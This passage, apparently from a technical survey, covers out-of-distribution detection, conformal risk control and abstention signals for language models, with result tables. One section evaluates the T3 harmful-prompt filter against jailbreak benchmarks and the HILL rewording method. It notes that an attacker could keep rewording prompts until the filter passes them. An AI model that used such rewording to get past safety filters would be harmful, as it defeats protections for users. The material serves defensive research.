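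This guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many chats pass the filter or how many of the accepted summaries are bad. Other conformal methods control other things, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that these differ in kind. Standard conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. A version for text generation outputs a set of responses of which at least one is acceptable. A set of five summaries is little help to a reader who can't tell which ones are acceptable.

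Even when a method limits the error rate across all questions, the error rate among those the system answers may be higher than an operator wants. Suppose a method guarantees that its set of candidate answers omits the correct one for at most 10% of all questions, and the system answers only when the set contains a single answer. If the system answers 400 of 1,000 questions, all 100 permitted misses could be among those 400, so a quarter of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

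*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules with two language models in nine environments that differed from the calibration data, aiming for at most 10% wrong among the answers given. With conformal sets, the models answered 54% and 74% of the inputs, more than with any other rule, but 24.5% and 12.1% of those answers were wrong. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 and 9 of the 27 tests per model (nine environments with three runs each).

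### Guarantees when the data shift

Exchangeability fails when the new texts come from a different distribution than the calibration set. If the calibration set contains only BBC articles, a chat's RMD will almost always be the highest, rather than being equally likely to take any rank. The risk measured on accepted BBC summaries is also not an estimate of the risk for summaries of chats. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee fails too, because it requires the labelled examples and the later inputs to come from the same distribution. Recent papers on abstention methods usually acknowledge this limit. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes its thresholds on held-out data and claims no guarantee under shift.

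A repair exists for one kind of shift. In covariate shift, as *To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022) defines it, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of correct answers for a given input stays the same. If stories make up 10% of the calibration texts and 50% of the texts in use, each story in the calibration set should count five times as much as before, and the other texts five ninths as much. In general, a text $x$ gets the weight

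$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{use}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{cal}}(x)}$$

The binary-logit score estimates the logarithm of a very similar ratio, with web pages in place of the texts in use. Weighting is least reliable for the shifts that are easiest to detect. When a classifier separates CNN from BBC articles almost perfectly, nearly all BBC articles get a weight close to zero and a few get very large ones, so the estimated risk depends on a handful of summaries. If the calibration set contains nothing like a chat, no weighting can show how large the risk is on chats.

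In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) require a minimum coverage as well as a limit on risk, because a system can meet almost any risk target by abstaining on nearly everything. Many earlier guarantees lack this requirement. Their procedure uses labelled examples from the original source to bound the risk and unlabelled examples from the new one to bound the coverage. It then returns either a refusal or a threshold that meets both requirements with a stated confidence. They assume covariate shift with a known upper limit on the weights, and prove that no procedure can work across all such shifts without further assumptions about the weights, however much data it has.

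In an audit of 1,024 combinations of settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates with exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates proved false. Standard weighted conformal prediction broke the joint requirement by a statistically significant margin in 40 combinations, and a plug-in rule, which treats estimates as exact, did so in 662.

The rules in *SHIFT-JEV* that bound the risk of the answers given, rather than the coverage of a set, fall between these extremes. They answered 33 to 60% of the inputs, and on average 5 to 6% of the answers were wrong, below the target of 10%. But they exceeded the target in 3 to 6 of the 27 tests, where a guarantee with 90% confidence would allow about 3. An operator who works in a single environment therefore can't rely on the average across environments.

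Liu and colleagues also tried their procedure on a shift that Kamath and colleagues had used, from the Wikipedia questions of SQuAD to the news questions of NewsQA, and it returned a refusal. They later estimated that, at every combination of targets they tried, the largest coverage that met the risk limit was below the required minimum.

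## What counts as unfamiliar to a general-purpose model

Most of the experiments so far had an obvious source of familiar data, such as the BBC articles of XSum for the summariser. A general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, has no such source because its developer trains it on a large part of the public web, then on example conversations, and then on ratings of its answers. To measure how far an input is from the training data, a researcher has to choose which of these data to use, and may not be able to get them because developers usually publish little of this material.

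### Why the definition strains

Hofmann and colleagues list three obstacles to OOD detection for large language models. The training data are often proprietary, and they are so broad that it is hard to find texts clearly outside them. Training also has several phases, so it is ambiguous which distribution $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ refers to. A model may have processed thousands of contracts during pretraining and none in its example conversations, so a contract can be familiar from pretraining but OOD relative to the example conversations.

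The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) calls a general definition of OOD inputs for these models "very difficult, if not impossible". It considers a definition more feasible for a specific application, where anything irrelevant to the main task can count as OOD. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that process images and text. Image researchers usually treat an object class absent from the training set as OOD, but nobody can list the classes absent from a training set that covers a large part of the web.

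One way around the problem is to control the training data completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos. The researchers then added typos to a chosen share of the words, so they knew which inputs were new to the model and by how much. This doesn't work for a model trained on the web, whose training data already contains most kinds of typo.

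Some changes in how a model is used don't appear in the text it receives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model's conditions of use include its goals and the way people interact with it, as well as its inputs. If a company lets its assistant issue refunds instead of only explaining them, the assistant's task has changed, but the customers' messages may be the same. If they are, a distance computed from those messages will be the same too.

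### Three substitutes for the training distribution

"Familiar" can mean close to the pretraining data, close to the fine-tuning data, or close to a reference set of inputs that the deployer expects. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a customer-service assistant on past conversations. One user pastes in a legal contract and asks for a summary. Another asks whether a tax introduced last week, after the model's training ended, applies to an order.

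| Meaning of "familiar" | Legal contract | Question about the new tax |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the pretraining data | familiar, since the web contains many contracts | looks familiar, since the web contains many questions about taxes |
| Close to the fine-tuning data | unfamiliar | looks familiar, since customers have asked about taxes before |
| Close to the deployer's reference set | unfamiliar, unless the shop expects contracts | looks familiar, and the shop wants the assistant to handle it |

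The three definitions give conflicting results for the contract. A detector based on the pretraining data would accept it, and the model might well summarise it correctly. A detector based on the reference set would reject it, which may be what the shop wants, since it doesn't offer legal advice. But the rejection then keeps the assistant to its intended tasks and is little indication of how good its answer would be.

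The tax question probably counts as familiar under all three definitions, because its wording and topic are ordinary and only the fact is new. Yet the model can't answer it reliably unless the prompt includes the new rules. If the user had asked about last week's election, the question might have counted as unfamiliar under the second and third definitions, but only because it has nothing to do with shopping. A distance score is therefore a poor way to find questions whose answers are too recent for the model.

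The definitions also require different data. Developers usually keep the pretraining data secret. The shop has the fine-tuning data if it did the fine-tuning itself, but many companies only write instructions for a model that its developer has already fine-tuned. The shop can always build a reference set and update it as its business changes.

### Averages and last tokens in a decoder-only model

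In a decoder-only model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it. An odd sentence at the end of a request therefore leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, and including them in the average dilutes the sentence's effect.

The problem is worse when every prompt starts with the same instructions, as it does in most chatbots. Suppose $m$ tokens of instructions precede a user's message of $n$ tokens. The vectors of the instructions are identical in every request. If $c$ is their average and $u$ is the average over the message, the average over the whole prompt is

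$$\bar z = c + \frac{n}{m+n}(u-c)$$

If the instructions are 500 tokens long, averaging embeddings over the whole input gives a 20-token message 4% of the weight and a 200-token message 29%. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of this average would depend heavily on the length of the message. Averaging over only the message's tokens avoids this.

The alternative is to use the last token, whose vector can reflect the whole prompt. However, the model is trained to predict the next token from this vector, so the vector may contain more information about the coming answer than about the topic of the request.

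Experiments don't settle which is better. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares average, maximum and last-token vectors for the MD, using Google's Gemma and a guard model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard model's last token clearly worked best on tests that included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and insecure code. The paper attributes this partly to the one-way flow of information and partly to the guard model's training, which uses the last token to decide on the label. The training explanation doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

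*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. The best probe using averages scored 0.774 at recognising high-stakes conversations in a dataset it had not been trained on, while the two using the last token scored 0.687 and 0.686. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on details spread throughout it, which may favour averages. But an earlier probe on a much larger model reached about 0.96 on the same dataset, so the choice of model may matter more than whether the probe uses averages or the last token.

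### Distance from known pretraining data

Hofmann and colleagues compared perplexity with the MD on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, and also tested AP-OOD, their attention-pooling detector, on the same texts. The model's pretraining data, the Pile, is public, so the first definition can be tested directly.

| OOD texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MD | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR95, perplexity | FPR95, AP-OOD |
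|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 | 72.66% | 88.34% |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 | 86.91% | 91.47% |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 | 68.60% | 40.34% |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 | 65.22% | 57.38% |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 | 2.85% | 1.52% |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 | 59.25% | 55.81% |

AP-OOD has the best average, but a filter based on it would still accept more than half of the OOD texts. Its higher AUROC also doesn't always mean that it accepts fewer OOD texts at a fixed threshold. On the 4chan posts, it has a much higher AUROC than perplexity but accepts more of them.

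The MD may do so badly because the Pile is so broad. A single Gaussian fitted to web pages, program code and research papers has to be very wide, so an unusual post may lie closer to its centre than a typical training text does, as in the earlier example with sport and politics. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is not an easy fix, because it subtracts the distance to a broad background. The in-domain data here already are that background, so the two distances would nearly cancel for every text.

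The annual reports are the closest of the five to the legal contract. No method detects them well, which fits the idea that formal business documents are familiar to a model trained on the web. The long COVID articles resemble the tax question in their recency, since most are probably newer than the Pile, which dates from 2020. Both perplexity and AP-OOD detect these articles fairly well. A short question may be harder to detect, because it may contain none of the many new terms and combinations of terms found in a whole article about a new illness.

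### Detection without fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define in-domain data by the task's dataset, whether or not the pretraining data contained similar texts. This is close to using a reference set. They computed embeddings of the in-domain texts with RoBERTa, an encoder-only model, without further training, and measured how far the embeddings of new texts were from these. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the in-domain texts.

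The table shows the AUROC for three shifts. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from online discussion groups, RTE contains pairs of sentences for testing logical inference, IMDB contains film reviews, and SST-2 contains single-sentence film reviews. Uppaal and colleagues split one news dataset by topic for the last row.

| In-domain and OOD texts | MD, not fine-tuned | MD, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, not fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned |
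|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and RTE | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| IMDB and SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| Some news topics and other news topics | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa places texts from each source in their own compact cluster, so texts from another source are easy to recognise. Fine-tuning splits the in-domain cluster into one cluster per class, and OOD texts can end up in the gaps between them. With one fine-tuning method, the AUROC for RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten. Fine-tuning does help with new topics from the same source, because without it the clusters overlap almost completely.

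A deployer with a reference set and an unmodified model may therefore be able to catch a contract among customer messages, but not a new kind of customer request. The near-perfect results are also partly due to easy tests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, repeated some of these tests using only the probability that a language model gives the whole text. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-domain data, treating improbable texts as OOD gave an AUROC of 0.063 for RTE and 0.008 for SST-2. They explain that shorter texts get higher probabilities, and the texts in 20 Newsgroups are much longer. Reversing the score would give 0.937 and 0.992, so a simple word count might do nearly as well. Length probably doesn't explain everything, since Uppaal and colleagues also detected the longer IMDB reviews with an AUROC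 of 0.990.

They represent each text by the vector of a marker at its beginning. This works in RoBERTa, where the vector draws on the whole text, but not in a decoder-only model, where it would be the same for every text.

The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on how it is done. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned larger models to generate text for the task instead of training a classifier. They found that a simple cosine distance outperformed other detectors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the same study also found that fine-tuning on in-domain data can improve detection.

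### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Zhang and colleagues use the fine-tuning data as the in-domain data and let the original model stand in for everything else. If $p_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the probability that the model gave a text before fine-tuning and $p_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the probability afterwards, the OOD score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}$$

Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations makes the model assign them higher probability, which lowers their score, but it should lower a contract's score much less. This is the likelihood ratio from the DNA experiments with a better background model, and it requires no embeddings or Gaussians. It requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the input before and after fine-tuning, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

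With Llama 2 7B, the ratio separated 20 Newsgroups from RTE, SST-2 and IMDB almost perfectly. On CLINC, the dataset of user requests, its AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.982 for a method that also used the intent labels. These requests resemble those a customer-service assistant receives, so the CLINC result is probably the better guide for deployers.

Like the RMD, the ratio can miss a text that is improbable under both models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on normal text messages and tested how well each score detected spam. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, whereas the plain probability reached 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. If a misspelling makes a message a thousand times less probable under both models, the ratio doesn't change. On a set of Enron emails, however, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for the plain probability.

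Short questions are also a problem because they contain little evidence that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, and a similar model for law on questions from outside their fields. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50, and answered 30. Because an answer like this is clearly strange, the researchers computed the ratio for the question, for the answer by itself, and for the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROCs.

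| Model | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

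The ratio for the question alone does worse than chance in four of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues prefer the ratio for the answer, which scores above 0.5 in all six. But for the mathematics model, the ratio for the answer given the question works better every time, while for the law model that same ratio is almost perfectly reversed on PIQA. A deployer without examples of unfamiliar questions couldn't know which version to choose. As with the copyright notices, the output can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the input, but the model has to generate an answer first.

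### A separate encoder and a set of safe prompts

A deployer who can't access a closed model's hidden states can still compute distances with a separate encoder, an open model that turns text into vectors. The score then measures how much a prompt differs from the reference set in that encoder's representation. It doesn't depend on the model that will answer, so it would be the same for a weak chatbot and a strong one.

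*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to block harmful prompts without needing examples of them. Its method, T3, combines three encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from 2025. The reference set contains about 40,000 harmless requests from three public collections of instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant). T3 classes a prompt as typical if it is similar to these requests and treats any other prompt as a possible threat.

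T3 computes four features from each of its three encoders, all based on nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest reference prompts. Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one of these balls and 0 otherwise, and density measures how many of the balls contain it. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference prompt. A simple density model, fitted only to harmless prompts, turns the twelve features into one score.

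Recall and coverage therefore depend on which other prompts are in the test. An insult tested with 2,000 similar insults has very close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no reference prompt. Among ordinary requests, the same insult would have a larger ball and might look more typical. Benchmark results could therefore be better than those of a system that receives a mixture of prompts.

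Ganguly and colleagues report the share of harmless prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. (The FPR95 used elsewhere is instead measured when 95% of familiar texts are accepted.) On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, this false-alarm rate is 2.0%. They compare it with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, though Google's Perspective API did better than DuoGuard in their results, at 51.7%. On another set of tweets, T3's rate is 3.5% and Perspective's is 10.7%.

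The harmless prompts in these tests come from the same collections as the reference set, while the harmful ones are often tweets or online comments, so T3 may partly be detecting that a tweet is not an instruction. Its good results in more than a dozen languages have the same problem, because the reference prompts were all in English. A German prompt might get a high score because it is harmful or because it is German. A deployer with customers in several languages should first check how T3 scores harmless prompts in those languages.

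The method is more convincing as a check that a chatbot stays on its subject. Nearly all the distance methods that Ganguly and colleagues tried worked very well when the reference set was mathematics problems and the OOD data was texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. The contract sent to the customer-service assistant is a similar case. The reference set may not need to be large, since T3's AUROC levelled off at about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts.

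### Inputs written to look familiar

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are OOD by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. This is true of garbled text and odd encodings, but a harmful request can also be a short, fluent question. The table compares the AUROC of DuoGuard with that of T3 when T3 uses a one-class support vector machine as its density model.

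| Test set | T3 | DuoGuard | T3's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.68 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.80 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.77 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.85 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.84 | 87.6% |

T3 is far ahead on offensive tweets but far behind on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful prompts can look much like ordinary questions. On those two datasets, a classifier trained to recognize harmful content has an advantage over one that only measures how unusual a prompt is.

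The reason is in their mathematical analysis. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmful prompts that lie outside the region occupied by safe ones. With enough reference prompts, the average precision of harmful prompts approaches $1-\alpha$. If every harmful prompt resembles a safe one, $\alpha$ is 0 and the limit is 1 for both kinds. Coverage can still differ if harmful prompts are more common than safe ones in some parts of the region. But coverage is averaged over many prompts, so this difference may not be enough to judge a single one.

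HILL, a published method, rewrites harmful requests as questions from someone who wants to learn. T3 detected these rewritten requests with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. However, they follow a common pattern, and T3 may have detected that pattern rather than the harm. Testing T3 on harmless questions from real students would show whether it flags those too.

T3 and all the other methods performed close to chance on another dataset, HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of chatbot responses and records which one people preferred. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses as the safe reference, but these often contained profanity, and the two responses in a pair could differ by a single word. A company that builds its reference set from unfiltered customer messages could have the same problem, because any abuse in them would be treated as typical.

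These tests probably overstate how well distance scores resist a determined attacker, because HILL exploits a chatbot's helpfulness and was not designed to defeat T3. Someone who can observe which prompts T3 blocks could keep rewording a request until it passes, and each rewording that brought the request closer to ordinary language would lower its distance. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 as a first filter that takes little compute, and passing prompts near the boundary to a method that can reason about the user's intent.

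## Abstention in general-purpose models: distance compared with other signals

A chatbot can fail on an ordinary question and do well on a strange one, so a developer deciding when it should not answer needs a signal that predicts bad answers. Embedding distance is one such signal. Others are the probability of the answer, the agreement between several answers, the output of a classifier trained on hidden states, and the model's own judgement.

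### The rival signals

Sequence probability is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. It falls with every extra token, so long answers get low values even when they are good. Perplexity corrects for length. Generating a single answer already produces the probabilities needed to calculate both measures, and neither requires labels.

Semantic entropy measures whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The model samples several answers, and a second model sorts them into groups with the same meaning. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of the probability that falls on group $c$, the score is

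$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked five times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra three times, in different words, and Sydney twice. If the five answers count equally, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers named Canberra, or if all five named Sydney, so the score misses errors that the model makes consistently.

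INSIDE, a method from 2024, also samples several answers but skips the grouping. It takes one hidden-state vector per answer and computes the covariance matrix of the $K$ answers. Its EigenScore is the average logarithm of that matrix's eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\lambda_k$$

INSIDE uses embeddings, as the Mahalanobis distance (MD) does, but it compares a model's answers with one another instead of with reference data. Similar answers have similar embeddings, so the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are small and the score is low. A small constant added to the matrix's diagonal keeps every eigenvalue above zero.

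A probe needs only one answer per question, but it needs labelled examples for training. SAPLMA, for instance, is a small neural network trained to classify statements as true or false from the model's hidden states.

Developers can also use the model's own judgement as a signal. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's judgement of whether it can answer the question. Either adds one short step and needs no labels.

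### Distances for single tokens

The plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) is poor at predicting bad answers. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested it and the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, averaging each answer's hidden states into one vector. On most datasets, abstaining by either score was about as good as abstaining at random, or worse. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but neither score beat sequence probability there either. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that this agrees with the results of an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024).

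Their remedy is to compute a distance for every token of the answer and average the distances afterwards. If $h_1, \dots, h_T$ are the tokens' hidden states at one layer and $\bar h$ is their average, then for a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(h_i; \mu, \Sigma) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar h; \mu, \Sigma) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(h_i; \bar h, \Sigma)$$

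The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average, which averaging them first would hide. It would solve the artificial example in which in-domain tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and OOD tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the tokens scatter around these points with a variance of 0.01 in each coordinate, a Gaussian fitted to the in-domain tokens gives them an average MD of 2 and the OOD tokens an average of about 200.

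The method also needs a reference set, but the training data of a general-purpose model are unavailable. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead have the model answer a set of training prompts and use an automatic measure to select its good answers. Short or numerical answers must match the reference exactly. Summaries and most long answers must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. They then fit a Gaussian at every layer to the tokens of the selected answers.

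For a new answer, the method averages the token distances in each layer. These averages are strongly correlated, so principal component analysis reduces them to ten numbers, which a linear regression uses to predict the answer's quality. Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the Gaussians on one part of the training data and the regression on the other, then refit the Gaussians on all the training data. A relative version takes each token's distance and subtracts its distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to the model's responses to background prompts.

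They add sequence probability in two ways. The first uses it as an extra input to the regression. The second, a hybrid, ranks an answer by sequence probability alone if its distance-based score is low, and by a weighted average of its sequence-probability and distance-based ranks if that score is high.

### What the token distances achieve

The results use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which compares a score's quality-abstention curve with the curves for random and perfect abstention. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than abstaining at random, 1 means it always rejects the worst answers first, and a negative value means it does worse than random. The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, with AlignScore as the quality measure for the three summarisation datasets and TriviaQA, and accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

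| Score | XSum | SAMSum | CNN/DailyMail | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.128 | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Perplexity | −0.108 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.689 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.096 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| EigenScore | 0.029 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.129 | 0.313 | 0.179 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
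| Relative token distance with regression | 0.181 | 0.282 | −0.004 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| The same, with sequence probability in the regression | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.016 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |
| Hybrid | 0.187 | 0.297 | 0.048 | 0.646 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

Across all eleven datasets, five of them scored with two quality measures, the distance regression beats sequence probability in 10 of 16 comparisons and SAPLMA in 13. This is good evidence that distances are useful features for a probe. The regression works best with sequence probability added, which accounts for most of its success on TriviaQA.

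Summarisation remains difficult. No score gets above 0.19 on XSum, where the model tends to be more confident in summaries that the article supports less well. Summary length alone can't explain this, since perplexity corrects for length and does almost as badly. On CNN/DailyMail, the distance scores are nearly useless and perplexity is the best of the eight scores.

The method uses labels twice, to select good answers and to train the regression. Without the regression, the score is the average token distance at a single layer, and middle layers usually work best. This score still beats the MD of averaged embeddings on every dataset except SAMSum, where the two are similar. The regression often matches or exceeds the best single layer, so one of its main benefits is that it removes the need to choose a layer.

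Removing the selection step as well means measuring distance to all the model's past answers, good and bad. This version needs no labels, but it did consistently worse. On MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), selection improved the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3. Much of the method's value therefore comes from knowing which past answers were good. On most datasets, 200 to 500 labelled examples did nearly as well as several thousand.

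Subtracting the distance to a background distribution, as the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) does, usually helped. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a computer through its screen, replacing the plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) with the RMD raised the AUROC for every open model and dataset, in one case from 0.386 to 0.859.

To test the method under distribution shift, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all datasets but one and tested it on the last. The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, with AlignScore as the quality measure except on MMLU.

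| Score | SAMSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.009 | 0.091 | −0.097 |
| Regression with sequence probability | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |
| Hybrid | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 |

The hybrid has the best average rank, which Vazhentsev and colleagues take as a sign of broad generalisation. But on the first three datasets it is within about 0.01 of sequence probability, which needs no training. Its gain is large only on MMLU, where it does better than when it was trained on MMLU itself (0.609), so its tuning may be unstable. They don't report how the distance regression does under shift without sequence probability, so it is unclear whether distance itself transfers.

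Another experiment used Mistral 7B to test whether distance could find false claims within long answers. Distance had an AUROC of 0.647, about the same as P(True) at 0.638. The best competing method, which checks whether likely alternative tokens would change the claim's meaning, reached 0.716, and combining it with distance raised this to 0.750.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. The two versions with sequence probability add 5 to 8% to the running time, whereas the methods that sample five answers add 315 to 700%.

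### Next-token prediction as classification

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, compare a language model that makes up an answer to an image classifier that must pick a wrong label for an object of a new class. A language model also ends in a linear classifier, with one class for every token in the vocabulary, so OOD scores for classifiers can rate each step of an answer. The average over the steps rates the whole answer.

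They adapt two such scores. Let $z$ be the final hidden state at one step, $w_v$ and $b_v$ the weights and bias for token $v$, $\hat c$ the token with the highest logit, and $\mu$ the mean of the hidden states in training. The first score, NCI, is

$$s_{\mathrm{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat c}^T (z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu \rVert}$$

The second, fDBD, measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token $c$ overtook $\hat c$:

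$$s_{\mathrm{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} \frac{\lvert (w_{\hat c}-w_c)^T z + b_{\hat c} - b_c \rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c \rVert \, \lVert z-\mu \rVert}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ tokens with the next-highest logits. Low values of either score suggest an error.

Nobody can compute $\mu$ for a model trained on the web, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. Llama 3.2 3B has no biases in its last layer, so this point is zero. NCI then equals the highest logit divided by the length of $z$. The numerator of fDBD is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

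For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $z$ is (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1. The first token has a probability of 0.88, and fDBD is $2/(\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{10})$, or 0.45. If $z$ doubles to (6, 2), the probability rises to 0.98 and fDBD stays at 0.45.

Both scores therefore measure how clearly the model prefers one token over the others. Neither compares the input with reference data, so they are closer to perplexity than to the MD. When Liu and colleagues instead estimated $\mu$ from the training questions of one benchmark, the AUROC of NCI fell from 0.661 to 0.628. The analogy with new classes is also loose, because a language model's vocabulary already contains every token that a correct answer needs.

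The scores do detect errors, though. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones on CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions), GSM8K, and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
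| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy (3 samples) | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD beats perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11. The AQuA results are the least certain, because with 254 questions an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, fDBD again beat perplexity on all three datasets, with 0.806 against 0.769 on GSM8K. Semantic entropy may suffer here because correct solutions can take many different routes, which makes them hard to compare. More samples might help it, although another sampling method that Liu and colleagues tried on AQuA hardly improved when they raised the number from three to ten.

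The scores can be computed from a single answer, and fDBD adds about 2% to the time per token. Their advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues also call their approach robust to distribution shift. This is plausible because the approach requires almost no fitting, but they report no experiments on shifted data.

### The signals on the same terms

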